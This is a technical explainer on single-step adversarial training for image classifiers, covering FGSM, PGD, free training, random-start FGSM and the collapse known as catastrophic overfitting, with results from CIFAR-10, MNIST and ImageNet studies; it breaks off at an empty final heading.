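# Single-step adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

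## Adversarial attacks and the cost of training against them

Adversarial examples are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Adversarial training makes the classifier resistant to them by including such images in its training. This normally requires a search of several steps to find a damaging change for each image, repeated throughout training, and the search accounts for most of the computation. Single-step adversarial training uses only one step, which reduces the computation several-fold. Partway through training, however, the classifier can lose nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks, often within one pass over the data, while its accuracy against the one-step attack rises. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, or collapse for short.

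### Adversarial examples and the budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as any valid image within a distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Most work on single-step training measures distance with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the customary budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an image network's answer on a photograph with a much smaller budget of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

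Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside that problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

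$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where f is the network, δ is the perturbation and the E stands for an average over labelled images. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that hurts the current network most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this worst case does little damage. If the loss at the worst perturbation is small enough, nothing inside the budget can fool the network on that image.

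That guarantee depends on finding the true maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard. This is infeasible for large networks, so every practical form of adversarial training approximates the maximum.

To update the weights, adversarial training finds a δ, treats x + δ as an ordinary training image, and takes the usual step. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when δ exactly maximises the loss and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry's group acknowledged, so they relied instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. The theorem does not justify training on a δ far from the maximum, which may teach the network to withstand that particular δ and little else.

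### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. For a small perturbation,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Suppose this holds exactly, so that the loss is linear inside the budget. The sum then splits into separate problems, one per pixel value, and each has an obvious answer: move by +ε where g is positive and by −ε where it is negative. Hence

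$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big),$$

which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The size of each gradient entry affects how much the attack gains from a pixel, and has no effect on how far the pixel should move.

A two-pixel example shows how FGSM works. Suppose a classifier computes the score s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5 and answers "cat" when s is positive. A cat image with values (0.50, 0.40) scores 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier is correct. The standard logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), is 0.55, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (−1.70, +1.28). With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, FGSM lowers the first value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The new image (0.40, 0.50) scores 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the classifier no longer answers "cat", and the loss rises to 0.91. The score has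 dropped by 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7, the largest drop possible within the budget. Following the raw gradient instead, scaled so that its larger entry is 0.1, would move the second pixel by only 0.075 and lower the score by 0.625.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression even though the logistic loss is curved, because the score is linear and the loss always rises as the score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to attack a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25.

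At 8/255, or about 0.031, the two-pixel classifier would still have been correct, because its score would have dropped by only 0.22. Real images have many more pixels. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each of its images has 3,072 values. In a linear model whose weights average 0.01 in absolute value, a perturbation of 8/255 per value can shift the score by about 0.96.

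### PGD: several steps

Deep networks are only roughly linear near an image. Suppose that along the direction FGSM picks, the loss rises until the perturbation reaches 3/255 and then falls. FGSM takes a single step to 8/255, well past the peak, where the loss may be lower than at the original image.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point inside the budget.
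2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every entry of δ back into the range from −ε to +ε, and clip the image back to valid pixel values.
5. Go back to the second step until k steps are complete.

In the example above, an attack with steps of 2/255 would move from 0 to 2 to 4, then back to 2 because the gradient has changed sign, and would hover near the peak. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, a setting others call PGD-7. Seven such steps could cover 14/255 in a straight line, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget with steps left for corrections.

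To check whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss, the same group started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This has turned out to be roughly right for networks trained this way. One of their networks had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

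### Counting the cost

Each gradient requires one forward pass, which runs the images through the network, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Standard training needs one of each per batch of images to update the weights, and adversarial training needs an additional pair for every step of the attack.

| Training method | Forward passes per batch | Backward passes per batch | Cost relative to standard training |
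|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

An epoch is one pass over the training set, so an epoch of FGSM training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) give the same figure in *Fast Is Better Than Free*. On one graphics card, their epochs took 25.36 seconds with FGSM and 104.94 seconds with PGD-7, a ratio of 4.1, close to the predicted 4 in the table. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10, training each for 100 epochs on the same schedule. FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and PGD training took 6,954, about 3.5 times as long.

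None of these runs is long by current standards. But when Wong and colleagues ran the original PGD-7 code on their own hardware, it took 4,966 minutes, or nearly three and a half days, to train a different network for 205 epochs on a dataset of thumbnail images. A factor of four matters at that scale, and on larger datasets it can determine whether anyone attempts adversarial training at all.

### Testing with stronger attacks than the training attack

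FGSM training reduces the loss at the points FGSM produces, so accuracy under FGSM is a poor measure of the model's robustness. Researchers test with stronger attacks, commonly PGD-50-10, which uses 50 steps and 10 random restarts. Wong and colleagues used a step size of 2/255. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly in all ten runs.

Even PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein trace this partly to its fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant causes this without changing its predictions. One published CIFAR-10 defence had this zero-gradient problem. Its robust accuracy was 79.67%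 against an improved PGD using cross-entropy, but 40.22% against a broader set of attacks.

That broader set is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that tune their own step size, one of them using a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. All settings are fixed, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. The single-step CIFAR-10 model from Wong and colleagues, which began each FGSM step from a random starting point, went from 46.06% to 43.21%. Mądry's multi-step model went from 47.04% to 44.04%. The single-step model lost no more accuracy than the multi-step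 one, which is good evidence that its robustness was real.

Models that fare much worse usually suffer from gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer lead an attack to the adversarial examples that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences at a leading conference relied on it, and broke six of them completely and the other in part. In those cases the defence's design caused the masking, for instance by including an operation with no derivative. Training can also cause masking unintentionally, by producing a network whose gradients point the wrong way.

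Their list of warning signs includes one-step attacks that beat iterative ones. That check would miss a network that has adapted to FGSM, because FGSM fails against it while PGD succeeds. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sign for this case, a large gap between reasonable single-step attacks and stronger ones. The networks it flags include two that were trained with single-step attacks at 16/255.

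### Catastrophic overfitting

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case in an FGSM-trained network on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about what a similar network scores on unperturbed images. The training attack no longer reduced accuracy, so the rest of the run was close to ordinary training with a little extra noise. Someone watching only the training loss would have thought the run was improving.

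Wong and colleagues coined the name "catastrophic overfitting", which is slightly misleading. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training images and badly on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, robustness to PGD drops to zero on the training images too, and the network has overfitted to the single-step attack used in training.

"Sudden" and "near zero" leave room for argument, so a fixed rule helps. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, counts a collapse when three things hold on validation images, which are images kept out of training:

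- accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch
- it then stays below 10% for the next three epochs
- accuracy under FGSM remains above 30% throughout.

The three-epoch condition excludes brief dips from which training recovers, and the FGSM condition excludes runs in which accuracy falls against everything. The choice of PGD-10 also matters. In one of Pan's runs, robust accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% while accuracy against PGD-10 collapsed.

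The thresholds suit CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but need care in other settings. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got only 22.24% accuracy under PGD-50-10 from single-step training with random starts, even with early stopping. A model with that accuracy cannot lose 30 points, so a threshold of a 30-point drop would miss even a complete collapse.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documents a separate problem, robust overfitting, in multi-step training. Late in a run, the loss on adversarial training images keeps falling while robustness on test images slowly declines. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, the test error under PGD-10 rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% at the end. A model with robust overfitting still resists about half the attacks on test images, whereas a model with catastrophic overfitting resists almost none, even on training images.

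## Single-step training proposed and abandoned, 2014 to 2019

### FGSM as a training method

Before FGSM existed, researchers already knew that mixing adversarial examples into the training data could improve a network slightly. Each example took a slow constrained optimisation to find, which ruled out large experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a cheap replacement, and FGSM let them build fresh examples at every weight update. Their training loss gave equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version:

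$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}),y\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) first reported the effect of adversarial training on accuracy on ordinary images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.25 cut the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% over five runs, matching the best published result for networks that get no information about how the pixels are arranged.

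Robustness improved far more, with the error rate on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, the group trained other networks on random noise of the same size. These still misclassified at least 86.2% of FGSM examples, so the gain depended on perturbations that followed the gradient. But the group measured this robustness with FGSM, the same attack it had used in training.

### Label leaking

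Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step adversarial training to ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a large image network, on 50 machines and replaced half of every batch with adversarial images. They drew a new perturbation budget for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget were robust only to attacks at that budget.

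The network trained with FGSM correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of FGSM images at 8/255, so the attack raised its accuracy by 12 points.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation depends on that label. The perturbation is also simple and predictable, and they believed the network had learned to recognise it and infer the label from it. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassified one made without it. When they tested the 2014 MNIST network, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the network still made more errors on adversarial images than on clean ones.

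Their remedy was to keep the true label out of the attack. Their preferred version takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With ordinary training, Inception v3 correctly classified 27.2% of images perturbed this way at 8/255. Adversarial training raised this to 74.5% and reduced accuracy on clean images by only 0.8 percentage points.

Single-step adversarial training did almost nothing against attacks with several steps. Under an iterative version of the same attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network scored 3.0% and the ordinary one 1.8%. Under repeated small FGSM steps, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.5% against 26.4%. The group also tried training on iterative examples, which took a lot of computation and gave no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

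Single-step training did give some protection against an attacker who cannot inspect the network's weights. Such an attacker can build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they also fool the target. At a perturbation size of 16/255, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network also fooled a second copy with different starting weights, compared with 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. The one-step attacks that the network had learned to resist were therefore the ones that transferred well.

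Removing the true label from the training attack may not prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect in networks whose training attack never used that label. The paper's proposed explanation is that, for some small perturbation budgets, the gradients it compares are slightly negatively correlated, so a full step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss. The one-step attack can then fail without the network having to decode a hidden label.

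### A network that weakens its own attacker

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general account. Single-step training minimises the loss at the FGSM point, and a flexible enough network can make that loss small in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that the loss is small everywhere inside the budget. Or it can reach what they called a degenerate minimum, where

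$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}),y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The loss is then small at the point FGSM picks and large somewhere else.

A small bump in the loss can make FGSM step in the wrong direction, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose that changing one pixel by +1/255 raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.12, but changing it by +8/255 lowers the loss to 0.01, and changing it by −8/255 raises it to 2.5. The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM changes the pixel by +8/255. Training then does not directly reduce the loss at −8/255, because it never evaluates the loss there.

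Tramèr and colleagues looked for this in the ImageNet network from Kurakin's group. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The two attacks' directions also became less aligned, with cosine similarity falling from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), which counts against the harmless explanation that the loss surface had become flat.

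The network they tested was trained on the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label. They also trained MNIST networks with FGSM based on the predicted class, and for one design the ratio fell from 17% to 0%. Label leaking therefore cannot fully explain the problem. They compared the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on its formal objective by behaving in ways its designer did not intend.

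Two attacks confirmed that the apparent robustness was misleading. The first transferred adversarial examples from another network. At a perturbation size of 16/256, the adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples made with its own gradients and 36.3% of those made with an ordinary Inception v4. An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one without it, so the reverse suggests gradient masking. The 2014 MNIST network had shown the same pattern to a lesser degree, with an error rate of 19.6% on transferred examples and 17.9% on its own. The result also undercut the hope that resistance to one-step attacks would protect against attackers who cannot see the weights.

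The second attack, R+FGSM, moves the image a little at random before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(z),\qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\big)$$

Here z is random Gaussian noise and α is smaller than ε, usually half of it. The attack still needs only one gradient, but it computes that gradient away from the bump next to the image. With the least-likely-class version of this attack, the network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random move gave an error rate of only 58.3%, so on this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient.

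The group also tried training with R+FGSM on MNIST. After 100 epochs, the network correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of PGD-20 examples. Wong and colleagues later attributed this failure to R+FGSM's restricted random starts.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the adversarial examples on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by changing its own gradients. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training cut the error rate under the worst transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%. That network placed first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the weights. It was still vulnerable to iterative attacks that used its own gradients.

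### PGD training becomes the standard

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that attack, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. They attributed this to label leaking and the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. At smaller budgets, they found that the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM produced examples near those found by PGD, which made it a reasonable training attack.

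That qualification seems to have had less influence than the failure. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that FGSM training had "long been dismissed as ineffective". They suggested that catastrophic overfitting may have caused the early failures. The early studies mostly tested networks at the end of training, so their results do not show whether a network had been robust earlier in training.

Kurakin's attempt at iterative training had failed, but PGD training worked on smaller datasets with networks that were large for the task. Small networks trained on PGD examples sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from clean images. On MNIST, a larger network trained on 40-step PGD kept 89.3% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. PGD training was also among the few defences to withstand the 2018 attacks that exposed gradient masking in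 other defences, so it became the default.

Adversarial training also needed large networks, which added to the computation. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's group made its network ten times wider, and training it took about 80 hours on the hardware that Wong's group used. Most laboratories lacked the hardware for adversarial training on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues used 53 GPUs in 2018 to train against a 10-step attack. Xie and colleagues used 128 in 2019 to train against a 30-step attack, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

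### "Free" adversarial training

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute the attack with little extra computation by reusing the backward pass that trains the network. That pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers to compute the gradient for the weights. Continuing it to the input also gives the gradient for the image. PGD training computes the two gradients in separate passes.

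One pass allows only one update to the perturbation, and a single update makes a weak attack. The group therefore trained on each batch m times in a row, which they called minibatch replay:

1. Take a batch of images x and keep the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch (at the very start, δ is zero).
2. Run x + δ forward through the network, then run one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for the images.
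3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
4. Add ε times the sign of the image gradient to δ, and clip δ back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had m passes, then move to the next batch.

The number of passes over the dataset falls by a factor of m to keep the total amount of computation the same. With m = 8, 200 ordinary epochs become 25 passes, and the network trains on each batch eight times in succession during each pass.

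Unlike PGD, which holds the weights fixed while it searches, free training updates them after every step, so each perturbation comes from a slightly older version of the network. Free training also differs in taking full steps of size ε. Because δ starts at zero, each of its entries can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong's group later gave the lack of intermediate values as one reason R+FGSM failed, but free training worked without them, so their absence cannot be enough on its own to make training fail.

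Repeating batches could also lower accuracy on clean images, since the network may forget earlier images while training on the current ones. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training on clean images with replay. Accuracy dropped as m grew, but even at m = 16 it stayed above the 87.25% clean accuracy of a PGD-7 network on CIFAR-10.

Their main CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255 and with the same wide network throughout, were:

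| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

At m = 8, free training matched the robustness of PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Five repeated runs gave nearly identical results. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, free training at m = 8 was more accurate than PGD-7 both on clean images (62.13% against 59.87%) and under PGD-20 attack (25.88% against 22.76%). Plots of the loss around a few test images showed no sign of gradient masking, although later work found that free training can collapse at larger perturbation budgets.

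On ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized image network, on one workstation with four GPUs in under 50 hours. At a budget of 2/255 and m = 4, it had 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% under PGD-50. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 76.0% and 0.05%.

At 4/255, free training was faster than PGD-2 training but less robust. It took 3,016 minutes and reached 31.9% accuracy under PGD-50, while PGD-2 training took 10,435 minutes and reached 36.4%. A larger network, ResNet-152, raised free training's accuracy to 36.0% but took about 2.4 times as long, or roughly 7,200 minutes, which used up most of the time saved.

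Free training remains a common baseline, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on a newer fast method, compares against both it and FGSM training. The method is called free because it adds little time to standard training, but standard training was itself slow in these experiments, and the CIFAR-10 network still needed 13 hours.

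## Random starting points revive single-step training, 2020

Free training and FGSM training both compute one image gradient for each weight update and take a full-sized step in the direction of its sign. Yet free training produced networks that resisted PGD, while most researchers had given up on FGSM training. Wong and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020, looked for the difference that made free training work.

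Free training never resets its perturbation, so the attack on a new batch of images starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. Wong, Rice and Kolter saw little reason why a perturbation computed for different images should suit the new ones. They concluded that free training's benefit probably came from starting the attack anywhere other than zero. If so, a random start should work as well, and training would not need to repeat batches.

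### The FGSM-RS algorithm

The resulting method is usually called FGSM-RS, for "random start". For each batch of images x, it works as follows:

1. For every pixel value, draw a starting perturbation η at random, with all values between −ε and +ε equally likely.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η, and move every entry of the perturbation by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
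3. Clip every entry back into the range from −ε to +ε.
4. Train on the resulting image, with one more forward and backward pass to update the weights.

In one line, the perturbation is

$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

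Random numbers cost almost nothing to draw, so an epoch takes as long as an epoch of plain FGSM training.

Wong and colleagues recommended a step of α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at the usual budget of 8/255. They worried that a step of ε from a random point often stops short of the edge of the budget, which might make the attack too weak. For a pixel value with a positive gradient, plain FGSM always adds 8 levels, while FGSM-RS starts at a random offset between −8 and +8, adds 10 and clips the result. A start of −2 or higher ends on the edge, at +8, and a lower start ends between +2 and +8. About 62% of pixel values therefore end on the edge, compared with half for a step of 8/255. With a step of 16/255, every pixel value ends on the edge, and the random start only affects where the attack computes its gradient.

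Tramèr and colleagues had got little robustness to PGD from training with R+FGSM, which moves every pixel value by ε/2 up or down and then takes a gradient step of ε/2. To find out which difference mattered, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 with every combination of the two starts and two step sizes, using ten random seeds for each:

| Start | Step | Accuracy under PGD |
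|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 (as in R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform between −0.3 and +0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform between −0.3 and +0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The uniform start accounted for most of the difference, and the longer step helped only when combined with it. The standard deviations in the top two rows are larger than the averages, so some of those networks must have ended up fairly robust and others hardly robust at all. A single run of R+FGSM training, such as the one Tramèr's group reported, could have produced either result.

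### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a PreAct ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the wide ones that Mądry's and Shafahi's groups had used. The single-step runs lasted 30 epochs on one graphics card. The table gives averages over three seeds, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-50-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (minutes) |
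|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM, zero start, early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, start from previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255, early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
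| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

Switching to a random starting point alone raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked nearly as well, as the group had predicted.

The PGD-7 network that Wong's group trained themselves was 4.6 points more robust than their best network trained by FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS), and only 1.4 points less accurate on clean images. FGSM-RS took less than a fifth of the time. The paper's abstract calls it "as effective as PGD-based training", which is true when it is compared with the published figure for Mądry's network, 45.80%, but that figure came from a weaker test with 20 steps and no restarts.

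The older figure was also easy to match, because long runs like Mądry's suffer from the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues documented. Wong's PGD-7 run lasted only 40 epochs and may have ended before overfitting reduced its robustness much, which would explain how a smaller network beat a wider one.

FGSM-RS still trailed PGD training in the 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao. It reached 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack after 1,902 seconds of training, while PGD training reached 44.33% but took more than three times as long. PGD training with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights, reached 50.49% in about the same time as PGD training alone. The FGSM-RS result varied by 5.33 points across three seeds, while both PGD results varied by less than 0.2.

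### Where the speed came from

Much of the reduction in training time came from two techniques unrelated to the attack. Wong's group borrowed them from DAWNBench, a competition to train standard image classifiers as quickly and cheaply as possible.

One was a cyclic learning rate. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update, and researchers usually held it constant for many epochs and then cut it sharply once or twice. A cyclic schedule raises it steadily from zero to a maximum and then lowers it steadily back to zero, which lets networks reach good accuracy in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The group set the maximum for each method as high as possible without the training loss diverging, which was 0.2 for FGSM and PGD but only 0.04 for free training.

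The other technique was mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It uses less memory and is faster on graphics cards with hardware built for it.

To compare methods fairly, the group ran each one for various numbers of epochs and found the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy:

| Training method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total time (minutes) |
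|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8, original code | 205 | 197.77 | 674.39 |
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |

This produced the paper's best-known result, a robust CIFAR-10 classifier trained in six minutes. But PGD-7 training also fell from 83 hours to 17 minutes, a factor of 284. About 20 of that came from needing fewer epochs, and the other 14 or so came from faster epochs, due to both a smaller network and faster arithmetic. Replacing seven attack steps with one cut the time by a further factor of 2.8. Each epoch was four times faster, but FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, while PGD-7 needed only 10.

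Free training gained much less from the new schedule. Its epochs were the fastest, but it needed 80 of them, so it took as long as PGD-7. This removed most of the reason to use free training on CIFAR-10, since its advantage had depended on slow training schedules that were no longer necessary.

### ImageNet in 12 hours

On ImageNet the group trained a ResNet-50 on one machine with four graphics cards, using two more DAWNBench techniques. The first was to stop applying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the layers that normalise the network's internal signals. The second was to train on small images first and larger ones later, with six epochs at 160 pixels, six at 352 and three on the entire image. An epoch took 20 minutes on the smallest images and 96 on the largest.

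They compared the result with free training at m = 4, again under PGD-50-10:

| Budget | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

FGSM-RS was about as robust as free training, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5 points lower at 4/255. The training times also slightly overstate its speed advantage, because the free training runs used 32-bit arithmetic. With mixed precision, free training would have taken 38.76 hours, about 3.2 times as long as FGSM-RS instead of 4.3 times.

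Free training performed poorly with the full set of DAWNBench techniques, reaching at most 27.81% at 4/255 with the same amount of computation as FGSM-RS. The group cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since they had tuned the techniques for FGSM-RS and a longer run might have recovered the lost accuracy.

They did not train an ImageNet network against a multi-step attack. The PGD-2 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained at 4/255 scored about six points higher than FGSM-RS under a similar test. The comparison is rough, but FGSM-RS fell short by a similar margin on CIFAR-10.

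### Exact verification on MNIST

FGSM training had previously produced networks that only looked robust, and even PGD-50-10 can miss adversarial examples, so Wong and colleagues also used a test that does not depend on any attack. In a small ReLU network, each internal unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, and everything else is linear. Mixed-integer linear programming represents each unit's state as a yes-or-no variable and searches for an image within the budget that the network misclassifies. If the solver proves that no such image exists, no attack within the budget can succeed, even one that does not use gradients.

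The method only works for small networks, so the group trained two on MNIST, each with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. They trained one with FGSM-RS and the other with 40-step PGD, both at a budget of 0.3:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.1 | PGD at 0.3 | Verified at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 89.90% | 96.7% |
| FGSM-RS | 99.20% | 97.53% | 88.77% | 96.8% |

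The two networks had nearly identical results, and their verified accuracy was within a percentage point of their accuracy under PGD, so PGD had missed very few adversarial examples. This rules out gradient masking as the explanation for the FGSM-RS network's robustness at 0.1. The solver could not finish in a reasonable time at 0.3, the budget used in training, so the verified result covers only a third of the training budget.

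MNIST is also an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness on MNIST without adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the evidence still comes from attacks, although the CIFAR-10 network also held up well against AutoAttack.

### Naming the collapse

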